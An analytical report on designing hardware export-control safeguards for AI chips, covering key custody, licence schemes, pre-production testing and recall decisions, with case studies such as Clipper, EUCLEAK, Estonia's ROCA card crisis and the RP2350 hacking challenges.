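The association's warning about trust is more serious, and the H20 dispute supports it. The Chinese regulator acted in response to a proposal, before any US law required tracking. It may also have had commercial motives, since China wants its companies to rely less on American chips. But NVIDIA's denial could not settle the dispute, because outsiders can't inspect the design closely enough to confirm it.

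NVIDIA's argument about single points of failure is strongest against operating licences, because many chips may depend on one licensing key. However, NVIDIA's GPUs already run only firmware that the company has signed, so its signing key is a similar weak point. The company's limit on cryptocurrency mining was also mandatory, although NVIDIA told buyers about it and it did not let anyone shut down a card remotely.

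A location check reads no user data, as its supporters say. Someone who stole a chip's location key could only lie about where the chip is, not listen to calls as they could have with a stolen Clipper key. But the Action Fund expects the checks to use the same channels as NVIDIA's existing attestation. If they also used the same key, a thief could pose as a secure chip and trick customers into sending their data. The location check should therefore have its own key.

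The software argument is true but incomplete, because a software update is enough only if the chip already contains a permanent secret key, which NVIDIA puts in each one. The Action Fund quotes NVIDIA as accepting that "software features, controlled by the user, are not hardware backdoors", but omits the word "optional" from the start of NVIDIA's sentence. A check required by law would not be optional. If the owner did control the software, a smuggler could turn the check off, and investigators' only lead would be that the chip was not responding.

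The Action Fund says that the Act forbids kill switches, but the clause it quotes only bars anyone from reading the Act as requiring one. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* notes that the draft leaves more invasive measures, such as slowing chips down, for later study. Foster told Reuters in 2025 that he wanted rules to keep unlicensed chips from starting up, and he plans a stricter bill in the new year that would require licences to operate advanced GPUs. A foreign buyer could reasonably expect licence requirements to follow location checks, even though the checks themselves can't stop a chip.

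### One key holder or several

The two agencies that held Clipper's keys were less independent than the White House had promised. NIST and the Treasury both answered to the president, and the manager of the whole programme worked at NIST. A thief would have had to steal from both agencies, but a president could have misused the system with only the cooperation of his own administration.

Requiring both shares also meant that losing either one would make the key unrecoverable, which is why the agencies kept backups. But every backup is another copy to steal. A threshold scheme, in which any two of three holders are enough, reduces this problem. In its simplest form, the designer hides the key *K* in a straight line, *f*(*x*) = *K* + *ax*, where *a* is random. The three holders receive *f*(1), *f*(2) and *f*(3). Any two of these points determine the line and therefore *K*, while a single point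 fits every possible key. (Real systems do this arithmetic with remainders after division by a large prime number.)

Suppose each share of the key independently has a 1% chance per year of being stolen and a 1% chance of being lost. If both of two shares are needed, the chance that a thief gets the key is 0.01%, but the chance of losing it is 2%. If any two of three shares are enough, both chances are 0.03%.

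The police also had to combine Clipper's key shares inside one machine whenever they used them. An AI safeguard can avoid this if the chip requires separate signatures from several holders, so that no complete key exists anywhere.

Extra key holders don't necessarily protect owners from a cut-off, because the holders can stop a chip by not renewing its licence. If a licence needs *m* signatures from *n* holders, any *m* of them can license a chip improperly, and any *n* − *m* + 1 can stop every chip by refusing to sign. For a fixed number of holders, requiring more signatures therefore makes improper licensing harder but a shutdown easier. With five holders and two required signatures, two could collude to license a smuggler, while four would have to refuse to sign before the chips stopped. Requiring four signatures reverses these numbers. A foreign buyer would prefer to require two signatures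 and a regulator worried about smuggling would prefer four, so they may have to settle on three.

### Separate keys for batches of chips

Each Clipper chip had its own key, but all compatible chips also shared a common key. Anyone who extracted the common key from one chip could have read the serial number in any access field. An AI chip can check licences with a public key, so it doesn't need a shared secret. The private key that signs the licences is still a risk, and Petrie would limit that risk by giving different batches of chips different keys.

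Suppose a regulator licenses a million chips and each key has a 1% chance of theft per year. With one key, there is a 1% chance that all million chips become usable without a license. With 100 keys, there is a 63% chance of at least one theft, but each theft affects only 10,000 chips. The average loss is 10,000 chips a year in both cases. Separate keys are still better, because a regulator can probably tolerate losing 1% of the chips but not all of them.

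The calculation assumes the thefts are independent. If the regulator keeps all 100 keys in one building, one burglar or dishonest employee could take them all. Smugglers would also seek out chips from a batch whose key had leaked, so the regulator needs to know which batches it has allowed into which countries.

### Open or secret designs

The government kept Clipper's encryption algorithm secret partly to protect police access. Denning and Smid explain that anyone who knew the algorithm could have built devices with the same strong encryption but no access field. To reassure the public, the government let outside cryptographers examine the algorithm, and they found no significant risk of a hidden weakness.

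Blaze found the flaw in the check on the access field by experimenting with a card, without any classified information. NIST then disclosed in its reply that government researchers had known and accepted that users could defeat the access feature with enough time and trouble. Secrecy had therefore hidden a deliberate compromise from the public, but not from a skilled researcher with a sample.

An AI safeguard's designers should publish everything except the keys. This also lets attackers study the design, so the designers should publish before they make the first chips, while they can still correct mistakes. They should also publish the weaknesses they have decided to accept, so that a government relying on the safeguard knows its limits.

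Publishing the design would give a suspicious buyer's experts something to compare with a sample chip, which NVIDIA's denial about the H20 did not. But publication alone wouldn't satisfy the buyer, who would still have to trust that the chip matches the design.

### If the key is stolen or destroyed

The consequences of theft and loss depend on what the key is for.

| Safeguard | If someone steals the key | If every copy is lost |
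|---|---|---|
| Clipper | The thief can decrypt calls from that phone | The phone still works, but police can't decrypt its calls |
| Mining limit | The thief can sign drivers without the limit | Existing drivers still work, but NVIDIA can't sign new ones |
| Location check | The thief can answer for that chip | The chip still works, but can't prove where it is |
| Operating licence | The thief can license every chip that accepts the key | Every such chip stops when its licence expires |

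Of these safeguards, only licensing stops the user's equipment if a key is lost. An enemy might therefore try to stop a country's AI chips by destroying the licensing key rather than stealing it. Denning and Smid say Clipper's backups were partly a defence against this kind of attack. An AI licensing body would need at least as much protection, with key holders in separate places and regular practice at recovering from the loss of one.

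Early renewal gives the body time to recover. If a licence lasts *L* days and the owner renews it every *R* days, the chip always has at least *L* − *R* days left. A 90-day licence with monthly renewals leaves at least 60 days. But a chip can run for up to 90 days after the body decides to stop it. If the body didn't recover in time, the owner of 100,000 chips worth $30,000 each would lose about $1.6 million a day in hardware value alone, assuming the chips last five years.

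Theft is harder to notice, because a licence signed with a stolen key looks genuine. The licensing body can keep a public log of every licence it issues and require chips to report the licence they are using. A reported licence missing from the log would reveal the theft. Smuggled chips would send no reports, so this method works only for chips whose owners stay in contact.

If a signing key is stolen, switching to a spare helps only if each chip stops accepting the old key, and a hostile owner won't install that change. Protection against such owners has to be in place before the theft. The simplest form is to require two signatures on every licence, made with keys held by different organisations, so that a thief who gets one key still can't license a chip.

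A specification should also say how the safeguard ends. Ethereum's switch away from mining made NVIDIA's mining limit pointless after 19 months, and a treaty on AI chips could also collapse or expire. Designers could include a final message that permanently removes the licence requirement, to be used if the licensing body closes or loses its keys. The private keys for that message would be the most valuable in the system, so the message should need more signatures than an ordinary licence, and each batch of chips should have its own version.

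## Testing the design before it becomes permanent

Signing keys, version counters and the code that checks updates all have to be right when the factory makes the chip. Designers rely on reviews to find mistakes before then, but even repeated reviews can miss one. In September 2024, a researcher disclosed a flaw that had gone unnoticed for about 14 years, through about 80 security evaluations.

### EUCLEAK

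Infineon, a German chip maker, supplies a software library with its security chips, small processors that hold secret keys and use them to sign messages. Thomas Roche of the security firm NinjaLab found that the time taken by one step of the signing calculation varied slightly with a secret number, a flaw he named EUCLEAK. An attacker with considerable skill, expensive equipment and a few minutes of physical access to the device could use the variation to work out the signing key and copy the device.

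As far as NinjaLab knew, every Infineon security chip running the library was vulnerable, including the trusted platform modules (TPMs) that protect cryptographic keys in many computers. Yubico's *Security Advisory YSA-2024-03* (2024) lists most of the company's older login keys as affected, and Swissbit's *Security Advisory SB-2024-01* (2024) covers login keys made by Swissbit. Electronic passports also use these chips, but NinjaLab had not tested any. Heise online's *EUCLEAK* reports that the BSI, Germany's federal cybersecurity agency, later said the German identity card was safe.

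Yubico learned of the flaw on 19 April 2024. On 21 May it began shipping keys that use its own library, partly to depend less on suppliers. But nobody can update a YubiKey's firmware after the key leaves the factory, a design Yubico chose because it believes updates can introduce new weaknesses. In its advisory on 3 September, Yubico told owners of older keys to keep them safe and to promptly remove a lost key from every account that accepted it. For some uses, they could also switch to a type of signature that the flaw didn't affect. Yubico rated the flaw moderate, at 4.9 out of 10, and had no active replacement programme.

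That advice was reasonable for people who use YubiKeys to log in, because a thief has to take the device first and the owner will probably notice. It would be useless for an AI safeguard that has to resist the chip's owner. Yubico also warned that someone who extracted an attestation key could make a fake YubiKey that passed as genuine. A regulator who relied on reports signed with the same library could likewise have been given forged reports that passed as genuine.

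### Why 80 evaluations missed it

The evaluations followed Common Criteria, an international scheme in which a laboratory tests a product against written security claims and a government body certifies the result. According to a reader's comment under Schneier on Security's *YubiKey Side-Channel Attack* (2024), the laboratories tested the TPMs one level below the highest level of resistance to attack and the other chips at the highest.

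If each evaluation had independently had a 5% chance of finding the flaw, the chance that all 80 missed it would be 0.95<sup>80</sup>, or about 1.7%. Either the chance was lower than 5% or the evaluations were not independent. The second is likely, because laboratories that follow the same guidance to examine the same code tend to look in the same places. A second certificate of the same kind would therefore add little assurance about an AI safeguard. Testing by a team that is new to the design and measures every operation that uses a secret would probably add more.

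FIPS 140-3, the US government's current standard for cryptographic modules, also relies on approved laboratories, which check a module against fixed requirements and confirm that its algorithms give the right answers. Infineon's library gave the right answers but leaked information through the time it took to compute them. Yubico lists its FIPS models among the affected products.

A certificate covers only the version the laboratory tested. One that BSI (2025) issued for an Infineon chip lists two firmware versions and is valid until 30 September 2030. Certifying only specific versions can delay security fixes. When NinjaLab published its findings, Infineon had a patch that, to NinjaLab's knowledge, had not yet passed a Common Criteria evaluation. The BSI later issued three new certificates for TPMs with updated software. If a rule allowed AI chips to run only certified firmware, owners would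 have to keep running the flawed version until the laboratory finished evaluating the corrected one. A specification should let chips run a security fix under temporary approval during its evaluation.

### What a proof can cover

In formal verification, a computer checks a mathematical proof that code meets its specification for every possible input, whereas testing tries only some of them. NVIDIA uses the method for some of its most sensitive firmware, which it writes in SPARK, a programming language designed for such proofs.

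In late 2018, a small NVIDIA team converted nearly all of two programs from the language C to SPARK in three months. One of the programs was a root of trust for other security processors. By 2022, more than 50 NVIDIA developers had trained in SPARK, and the company used it in parts of its boot ROMs and GPU firmware, according to AdaCore's *NVIDIA*. In much of this work, engineers prove only that the code has no run-time errors, such as writing outside the memory set aside for it. For some critical parts, they also prove that the code does what its specification requires.

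An NVIDIA manager said that about 70% of common published software flaws can't occur in SPARK. He had expected development to take twice as long as in C, but found the delay a "minor annoyance" when the team kept to small, isolated programs. His comments appear in an account by AdaCore, which sells the tools for SPARK, so the account is likely to be favourable. AdaCore's later *Proving Safety at Scale* (2025) explains that NVIDIA still proves only selected modules. When proved code calls code in another language, engineers have to test what that code returns.

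Such a proof would probably have caught the memory errors in the boot ROMs of the Tegra X1 and the iPhones that checkm8 affects. A safeguard's base ROM should be small anyway, which makes it one of the easiest parts to prove.

### What lies outside the model

A proof about code shows that the code meets its specification if the hardware behaves as the model describes. For a boot ROM's signature check, the usual model is a processor that carries out every instruction correctly, and the proof shows that no input can make that processor run an unsigned program. If a physical disturbance makes a real processor skip the check, the proof no longer applies because the model doesn't include that behavior.

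Engineers could extend the model and try to prove that the program stays safe even if the processor skips any single instruction. A run of 5,000 instructions has 5,000 such cases, or about 12.5 million if the processor can skip two. The engineers would still be assuming a limit on how many faults an attacker can cause.

In 2021, NVIDIA's own security researchers found a way around the proof of firmware written in SPARK. Moy (2021) recounts in *When the RISC-V ISA is the Weakest Link* that they had to look outside the software for a weakness. They found one in the RISC-V instruction set and exploited it by physically disturbing the chip. RISC-V International attributes the risk to an ambiguity in the specification. Moy, who works for AdaCore, presents the episode as a success for SPARK, and it is one, since the attackers failed to get in through the proved code. But an owner trying to bypass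 a licence could still do so through a weakness the proof doesn't cover.

seL4 is a small operating-system kernel with a machine-checked proof, and its developers list the proof's assumptions in *What the Proofs Assume*. The proof assumes that nobody has tampered with the hardware and that about 340 lines of low-level code are correct. It leaves out about 1,200 lines that run at start-up. The proof that secrets don't leak does not cover timing, so it would not rule out a flaw like EUCLEAK or Spectre. Work on the timing problem continues, for example in Liang's 2025 student thesis, *Refining seL4's Accounting of Touched Addresses for Time Protection*.

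The seL4 developers argue that a short list of assumptions is a strength because people can concentrate on checking it. The maker of an AI safeguard should also publish a short list of assumptions and test each one on real chips.

### Designs that anyone can read

Infineon's library was closed, so Roche first had to study another product with a similar chip to learn how the library worked. OpenTitan and Caliptra, the two open designs for a root of trust, spare reviewers this work. In April 2024, before production, OpenTitan's *Earlgrey PROD M2* listed what had changed since the engineering samples. The designers had removed one layer of the scrambling that protects data in ROM and working memory. Anyone who objected could say so while the designers could still restore the layer.

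Openness also helps after production if buyers can find out which errors are in their chips. OpenTitan has a public issue tracker that covers its boot ROM, but the tracker mixes faults with feature requests and problems in the tests. A numbered list of known errors for each chip version would be more useful to buyers. OpenTitan is developing a second generation, and its documentation keeps the first production design as a separate version, which is a good basis for such a list. A specification could require this kind of list from any manufacturer, including those with closed designs.

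But publishing a design doesn't guarantee that anyone competent will review it. Reviewers who only read the design also can't measure how a finished chip behaves under physical attack.

### Paying people to break a chip

In August 2024, Raspberry Pi, a British maker of small computers, launched the RP2350, a chip that costs about a dollar. The company offered $10,000 to the first person to extract a secret from the chip's permanent memory within a month. Nobody succeeded, so the company doubled the prize and extended the deadline to the end of the year.

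Four entries succeeded, and Raspberry Pi paid each the full $20,000, according to the company's *Security through transparency*. A team hired separately by the company found a fifth weakness. All five attacks needed physical access to the chip. *Security through Transparency*, by Muench, Cullen and colleagues, explains that they worked despite features the designers had added to resist such attacks. Raspberry Pi said it had overestimated how well its fault detectors worked and how hard it was to cause several faults reliably.

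The company announced these results in January 2025, five months after the launch. The three boot ROM flaws in phones and consoles took two to nine years to become public. The cases are too different for a strict comparison, but they suggest that an organised search with a prize can find flaws much sooner.

At the end of July 2025, Raspberry Pi released a corrected version called A4. Raspberry Pi's *RP2350 A4, RP2354, and a new Hacking Challenge* reports that A4 fixed four of the five weaknesses, three of them in the boot ROM. The fifth, in the permanent memory itself, remained, and the company promised guidance on storing secrets to limit the harm. The chip's metal wiring sets the contents of this boot ROM, so the factory could replace them without changing the transistors. The designer of an AI chip could set up its boot ROM the same way to make a correction faster and cheaper, but the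 correction would still help only new chips. Raspberry Pi withdrew its remaining stock of the old version, but it had already sold more than half a million boards.

The four prizes came to $80,000, or about 16 cents for each of those boards. If the company had run the contest on test chips before the launch, it could have avoided selling so many boards with the flaws.

### What it means when nobody wins

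Raspberry Pi's second contest offers $20,000 for a way to extract an encryption key by measuring the chip as it works. Nobody had won after almost six months, so the organisers turned off one of the defences to make the task easier and later extended the deadline to 31 October 2026, according to Raspberry Pi's *RP2350 Hacking Challenge 2* (2026). A reader replied that the prize was too low to attract people with the necessary skills.

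In September 2026, Ledger Donjon's *Photon-Emission-Guided Laser Fault Injection Enables RP2350 Secure Debug* described how researchers had extracted a secret from the corrected A4 version of the chip. The chip has a permanent setting that turns off its debugging features, but trusted software can override it, and the researchers turned the features back on. They needed physical access, had to damage the chip's package, and used about $250,000 of laboratory equipment. Few people would buy such equipment to win $20,000. But $250,000 is less than the price of nine AI chips at $30,000 each, so the expense might not deter someone trying to defeat an AI safeguard. The case also shows why designers should check what can override each "permanent" setting.

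If an attempt costs *C* and has a chance *p* of success, the prize has to be at least *C*/*p* to make the attempt worthwhile for the money alone. An attempt that costs $300,000 and has a one-in-five chance of success would need a prize of at least $1.5 million. That is about 0.2% of what Intel expected to spend on repairing and replacing machines with its faulty Cougar Point chip.

If nobody claims a prize, the organisers also don't know how many people tried. They can find out by hiring some teams and requiring a report even if the attack fails. But this evidence accumulates slowly. If ten equally skilled teams fail independently, the 95% upper limit on the next team's chance of success is still 26%. It takes 59 failures to bring the limit below 5%, and that limit doesn't apply to a team with a much larger budget.

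Different flaws call for different methods. These are judgements about which one would have had the best chance of catching each flaw before production:

| Flaw | Best chance of catching it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Tegra X1 and checkm8 | Formal verification | A proof that the code has no run-time errors should rule out memory errors |
| usbliter8 | Attacks on sample chips | It depended on a fault in the USB hardware |
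| Spectre | None as practised before 2018 | The specifications did not cover timing |
| EUCLEAK | Open code, with measurements by a new team | The answers were right, but the timing varied |
| EntrySign | Open code | Outside experts could have examined how the chip checked signatures |
| RP2350 boot ROM flaws | Public challenge | It did find them, although after launch |

### When AI does the searching

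AI systems now find software flaws that people have missed. In August 2025, AI systems in the final of a contest run by DARPA, a US military research agency, found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in real programs and 18 others that they had not planted. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD. All of these flaws were in software, not chips. A team from the University of Idaho won an international AI challenge on the security of chip designs, but the win is not evidence that AI has found a flaw in a chip on sale.

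Designers should still expect the methods to work on chips. Boot ROM code is software, and engineers describe a chip's circuits in a language much like a programming language, so an AI tool that can read programs can in principle look for mistakes in both. AI will probably speed up physical attacks less, because someone still has to prepare the chips and take the measurements.

A simple model shows who would benefit from a faster search. Suppose a flaw takes eight years to find on average, roughly as long as Apple's two boot ROM flaws took to become public, and the chance of finding it is the same every year. If AI makes everyone's search *k* times as fast, the chance of finding the flaw within *t* years is 1 − *e*<sup>−*kt*/8</sup>. The last column covers flaws that the trial missed but someone found during ten years of use.

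| Speed of search | Length of trial | Found in the trial | Missed, then found in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 year | 12% | 63% |
| Ordinary | 3 years | 31% | 49% |
| Five times as fast | 1 year | 46% | 53% |
| Five times as fast | 3 years | 85% | 15% |

With a one-year trial, the faster search does little to reduce the chance of trouble later. The designer finds more flaws, but someone will almost certainly find whatever is left. With a three-year trial, the faster search cuts the chance of trouble from 49% to 15%. Faster discovery is therefore a reason to lengthen the trial.

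The model optimistically assumes that the designer's tools are as good as the attacker's. A chip that ships in 2030 may still be in use in 2040, when its owner can attack it with AI systems that didn't exist when the designer finished testing. This favours a smaller permanent core, since attackers with better tools then have less code to search for mistakes. It also favours open designs, because defenders can repeat the search each time the tools improve and at least learn of a flaw early.

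### A staged plan

These results support introducing a safeguard in stages, with the permanent parts last:

1. **Firmware on existing chips.** Cooperative owners run a version that reports but can't stop the chip. A mistake costs an update and some false reports.
2. **Sample chips.** The manufacturer makes a small batch with the intended boot ROM, keys and circuits, and publishes the design, the proofs and their assumptions. It hires several teams to attack the samples and opens a prize to everyone else.
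3. **A limited release.** A few thousand corrected chips go to data centres that inspectors can visit. The licence check runs and records what it would have done, but a failed check doesn't stop the chip.
4. **Full production.** The manufacturer fixes the design and turns on enforcement. The prize stays open, because a flaw that an outsider reports is better than one that an owner keeps secret.

The first stage tests the servers, the reports and the update process. The second stage adds the new silicon and paid attackers, who stand in for a hostile owner. The third stage mainly tests for mistakes that would stop honest users. If 5,000 chips each checked their licence once a day for a year without a wrong refusal, the 95% upper limit on the error rate would be about one in 600,000 checks. A million chips making daily checks could still average up to 1.6 wrong refusals a day.

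The specification should state in advance which findings would return the design to an earlier stage. A flaw in the permanent core should restart the trial, because the corrected core is new code that nobody has attacked, but a flaw in replaceable firmware need not restart it. The manufacturer should also record where every trial chip goes and be able to retire it, so that chips with a discarded design don't stay in circulation.

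The trial would delay the safeguard, and in the meantime existing chips without it would remain in use and smugglers could go on buying them. But a three-year trial would fit within the four years that the Chip Security Act allows for assessing and requiring stronger mechanisms, if sample chips were ready in the first year. If they weren't, the Commerce Department could require the firmware version during the trial and wait until it ended to require the permanent version.

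## Deciding whether to recall, replace or live with the flaw

Even a long trial will miss some flaws, and a few of those will be in parts of the chip that nobody can change. The manufacturer can then respond in five basic ways.

| Response | What happens to devices in use | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | The maker sets out to take affected devices back | Intel's Cougar Point chip, 2011 |
| Free replacement on request | Owners who ask get a corrected device | Intel's Pentium, 1994 |
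| Mitigation | An update limits the harm, often at a cost in speed | Spectre, 2018 |
| Switching a feature off | The device loses the function that exposes the flaw | Cisco's equipment with the Tegra X1, 2018 |
| Doing nothing | Owners get advice at most | Toradex's modules with Tegra chips, 2018 |

### The Pentium division flaw

In November 1994, news spread that Intel's newest processor, the Pentium, got certain divisions wrong. A mathematics professor in Virginia had noticed the errors. Intel then disclosed that it had known about them since the summer, which infuriated many customers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Intel, in Shift, to Offer Free Replacement of Flawed Chip*.

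Intel at first replaced a chip only if it decided, after talking to the owner, that a new one was needed. Customers objected, newspapers covered the story, and IBM said it would stop shipping Pentium chips. On 20 December, Intel (1994) changed its policy and offered to exchange the processor for any concerned owner. Andrew Grove, its chief executive, apologised to people who had found the old policy "arrogant and uncaring". He still called the flaw "technically an extremely minor problem", The Moscow Times reported.

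A company official first put the cost at $30 million or more. Intel's 1994 annual report records a charge of $475 million before tax, about 16 times as much. Part of that charge covered the lost value of unsold flawed chips rather than owners' requests for replacements. By the time Intel announced the figure, it was shipping only corrected Pentiums, according to The Moscow Times, so it could supply the replacements it had promised.

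MicroDesign Resources (1995), a publisher of technical newsletters, thought much of the criticism of Intel's statistics was unjustified and concluded that "the issue was image, not statistics". That seems right, because when Intel reversed its policy, its estimate of the harm had not changed but its customers had lost patience.

In 1997, Intel confirmed a flaw in its latest processors but did not expect to replace any, saying that software could repair it (Los Angeles Times, *Intel Confirms Flaw in Latest Chips*). In 2011, Intel had no software repair for the flaw in its Cougar Point chipset, but it began making replacements within days (CRN, *Lessons Learned*).

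### Estonia's identity cards

Most Estonians carry an identity card with a chip that holds secret keys. They use it to log in to their bank, sign contracts and vote online. On 30 August 2017, researchers told the Estonian Information System Authority (RIA) about a flaw, later known as ROCA, in the cards' Infineon chips.

The cards used RSA, a method in which each public key is the product of two large secret prime numbers. The method is safe only if nobody can work out the primes from the product. Infineon's library chose primes that followed a pattern, which made them much easier to find. An attacker could therefore calculate a card's private key from its public key without touching the card.

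In Estonia, a country of 1.3 million people, about 800,000 ID cards had the flaw, according to RIA's *Estonia resolves its ID-card crisis* (2017). The police said they would have to void the certificates of all the affected cards if anyone cracked even one, the newspaper Vaba Eesti Sõna reported. A certificate is the state's signed confirmation that a key belongs to a particular person, and online services reject a card without one.

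The state suspended 760,000 certificates at midnight on 3 November, 65 days after the warning, without waiting for a confirmed break. SC Magazine reported that researchers had by then found the flaw to be more dangerous than they first said. The cards remained valid as physical identification, according to SEB's customer guide *Eight steps to renew ID-card certificates* (2017), but their owners could not use them to log in or sign.

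Nobody could correct the faulty library in the chips, but the cards could accept a new application, and the chips also supported elliptic-curve keys, which the faulty routine did not generate. The repair switched the cards to these keys and left the bad code in place, unused. Owners could install the new application and get new certificates from a home computer or at a police office.

The Estonian technology company Cybernetica says the idea came quickly, mainly because there were few alternatives. Most of the time went into writing and testing the new application, adapting the remote update system, and preparing banks and other services to accept the new keys. Estonia could do this in two months because it already had a way to update cards remotely. About 18,000 of the affected cards predated that system, and ERR News' *18,000 people unable to update their ID cards remotely* reported that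 their owners had to visit a police office.

About 330,000 people, or 43% of those with suspended cards, updated their cards in the month after the suspension. Many of the rest probably seldom used the card online. They had until 31 March 2018 to update, after which the state would end the old certificates for good, according to LHV's *Important information for ID-card users*.

Other countries had bought chips with the same flaw. IT Pro's *Ex-Estonian president* reports that Spain's police deactivated the certificates on identity cards made since April 2015, which a Spanish newspaper estimated at more than 17 million. Estonia's former president, Toomas Hendrik Ilves, complained that other governments were keeping quiet. He said that Infineon had found the flaw in February 2017, and that neither it nor Gemalto, which made the cards, had told Estonia.

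Schneier's *Lessons Learned from the Estonian National ID Security Flaw* (2017) quotes recommendations to increase capacity to update and replace cards, have alternatives to a single identity system, and be ready to change the cryptography. RIA's *Estonia Offers Recommendations in the Light of eID Vulnerability* adds that governments can pool their influence when they buy and certify technology.

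An AI chip could follow the same advice if it had two unrelated ways to sign its reports and verifiers accepted both from the start. A second method helps because unrelated methods seldom fail together. Estonia avoided a flaw in Infineon's RSA keys by switching to elliptic curves. EUCLEAK, an Infineon flaw disclosed in 2024, affected elliptic-curve signatures but not RSA.

Estonia's old signatures also remained valid, because legally binding signatures there carry a time stamp, which people could use to show that they had signed before the flaw became known. A regulator should time-stamp AI chips' reports too, although a stamp would be weaker evidence if the chip's owner might have found the flaw before it became public.

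### Two decisions about security keys

Yubico's login keys can't accept new firmware, so the only full fix for a firmware flaw is to replace the key. In June 2019, the company announced free replacements for keys running two firmware versions of its YubiKey FIPS Series, a line certified for US government use. Some of the random numbers these keys produced just after powering up were partly predictable, which could weaken the secrets made from them. Yubico knew of no attack that had used the flaw. It had been contacting customers before the announcement and estimated that most affected keys had already been replaced or were being replaced.

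After EUCLEAK, Yubico gave advice instead of new keys because replacement would have cost more this time and an attack was less likely. The flaw affected most of its older keys, not just one specialised line, and was expensive to exploit.

### Why Spectre and Meltdown led to no recall

Processor makers did not recall the chips affected by Spectre and Meltdown. Every fast processor on sale was vulnerable to Spectre, so a replacement would have helped little, and operating-system updates were enough to address Meltdown.

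Owners of Intel computers sued. They alleged that the fixes slowed their processors and did not completely solve the problem, according to Law Street Media's *Consumers Appeal Loss in Intel Microprocessor Security Vulnerability MDL*. A federal court in Oregon combined the cases, which covered chips going back to 2006, as Intel's law firm Williams & Connolly (2023) recounts. The court dismissed the last claims in July 2022. An appeals court upheld the dismissal on 2 November 2023, and the Ninth Circuit's *In re Intel Corp. CPU Marketing, Sales Practices and Products Liability Litigation* (2023) gives two main reasons:

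- **No duty to disclose.** Under the California law that applied, Intel had to disclose the flaws only if they were central to what a processor does. The owners never alleged that their processors had stopped computing. Security might matter to buyers, but that did not make it central to the chip's function.
- **No unfair conduct.** The owners had not plausibly shown that the loss of speed outweighed the protection they got from the patches.

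The decision is not binding precedent, and consumers have brought at least one later case over speculative execution, *Smith v. Intel Corporation* (N.D. Cal. 2024). But under the decision's reasoning, similar lawsuits would be an unreliable way to get a broken AI safeguard repaired. A chip whose licence check fails can still compute, often for longer than the rules allow, so its central function is intact. The buyer has lost nothing, and the people at risk are outsiders who never bought the chip and have little basis to sue under consumer law. If a government wants the manufacturer to pay for replacements, it must require this in a statute or purchase contract before the chips are sold.

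### What the Cyber Resilience Act requires

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act goes further than the California law by making manufacturers responsible for a product's security after the sale. It covers products with digital elements supplied in the EU. A March 2026 draft of the European Commission's *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026) lists integrated circuits among its examples.

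| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 10 December 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| 11 September 2026 | Makers must report exploited flaws and severe incidents, including those in products already on the market |
| 11 December 2027 | Most other duties begin |

The Commission published its final guidance on 27 July 2026. It is not binding, but Jones Day (2026), a law firm, expects national authorities to use it.

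When a manufacturer learns that an attacker is exploiting a flaw in its product, it has 24 hours to send an early warning and 72 hours to send a fuller notice. Both go to a national cybersecurity team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, through a single website that was running by mid-September (Markovic, 2026, *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*). A final report is due within 14 days after a fix or mitigation becomes available (ENISA, 2026, *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities*). If a hardware flaw has no fix or mitigation, the 14-day period never starts, but the national team can ask for interim reports.

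From December 2027, the maker must also handle flaws throughout a support period. The period must reflect how long people will probably use the product and must last at least five years, unless the product's expected life is shorter. If the product doesn't meet the Act's security requirements, the maker must correct it immediately, withdraw it from sale or recall it, "as appropriate". National authorities can order any of these steps if they find that a product breaks the rules and poses a significant risk.

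A five-year support period would be too short for some boot ROM flaws. Apple's two flaws became public about eight years after the first sale, so the earliest buyers would no longer have been covered. The maker of an AI chip that is likely to run for ten years should have to support it for ten. The Act's security requirements also won't apply to units that companies placed on the market before 11 December 2027, unless someone substantially modifies them later. Each unit's own date counts, so two identical chips can come under different rules.

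### Hardware that nobody can patch

Official guidance on the Act treats recall as a last resort. A manufacturer doesn't have to patch every flaw. Depending on the risk, it may be enough to publish a workaround, change the manual or tell users how to turn off the affected feature. In exceptional cases, where a hardware flaw creates a very significant risk and no measure can bring the product back into line with the Act, the manufacturer may have to withdraw or recall it.

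One of its examples is an office printer with a debugging connection that the maker left switched on. To exploit it, an attacker would have to break a seal, take the printer apart and solder wires to the circuit board. The guidance rates the risk as very low and suggests that the maker may only need to document the flaw and give advice. This is sensible for a printer because its owner has no wish to attack it. The same flaw could justify recalling an AI chip with an operating licence, because the owner has both the chip and a motive to open it.

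The reporting duty has a similar gap. ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions* quotes the Act's definition of an actively exploited vulnerability, which requires reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited the flaw "without permission of the system owner". An owner who bypasses a safeguard on their own chip has given permission, so the manufacturer would apparently not have to report the bypass. A regulator might argue that it was a "severe incident", since the Act defines those by their effect on the product. It would be safer for the safeguard's own rules to require the manufacturer to report any bypass, regardless of who did it.

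The Act also requires the maker to tell affected users about an exploited flaw and what they can do about it. This helps users who want protection, but it could alert a hostile owner to a way around the safeguard. The Commission's draft allows makers to limit the details they give and to tell only the customers concerned, but some of those customers may want to bypass an AI safeguard. The maker should tell the regulator first and give owners only the instructions they need to install a mitigation or return the chip.

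### Five criteria for a recall

The cases suggest five questions, which a specification can settle in advance instead of leaving to a manufacturer under pressure.

For a flaw in a safeguard, the time and money needed to unlock each additional chip matter more than a standard severity score. Replacement is urgent if both are close to zero, but closer monitoring may be enough if each chip takes weeks of laboratory work.

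**Who bears the harm?** Pentium owners risked wrong answers and Estonian cardholders risked identity theft, so they demanded action. The maker hears fewer complaints when a flaw harms people other than its customers. A flawed AI safeguard could do that, so someone besides the customers, most naturally the regulator, has to be able to trigger a recall.

**Is there a substitute?** Intel could replace flawed Pentiums with corrected ones, and Estonia could switch to a second kind of key on the same ID cards, but nobody had a fast processor that was free of the Spectre flaw. If no corrected AI chip exists yet, a recall would only take computing power away from honest owners.

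**Can supply meet demand?** If a factory has made flawed chips at a steady rate for two years, replacing them all takes two years of its full output, leaving nothing for new customers. Replacement is faster when output is growing. If output doubles every year, all the chips made in earlier years add up to less than the coming year's output, but replacing them would still take almost a year of production, after the months needed to correct the design.

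Most owners in these cases wanted the repair, or at least had no reason to refuse it. The main exception was the Nintendo Switch.

| Flaw | Who mainly bore the risk | Corrected hardware | Response for devices in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentium division | Owners | Available at once | Free replacement on request |
| ROCA in Estonia | Cardholders and online services | Not needed for most cards | Suspension, then an update |
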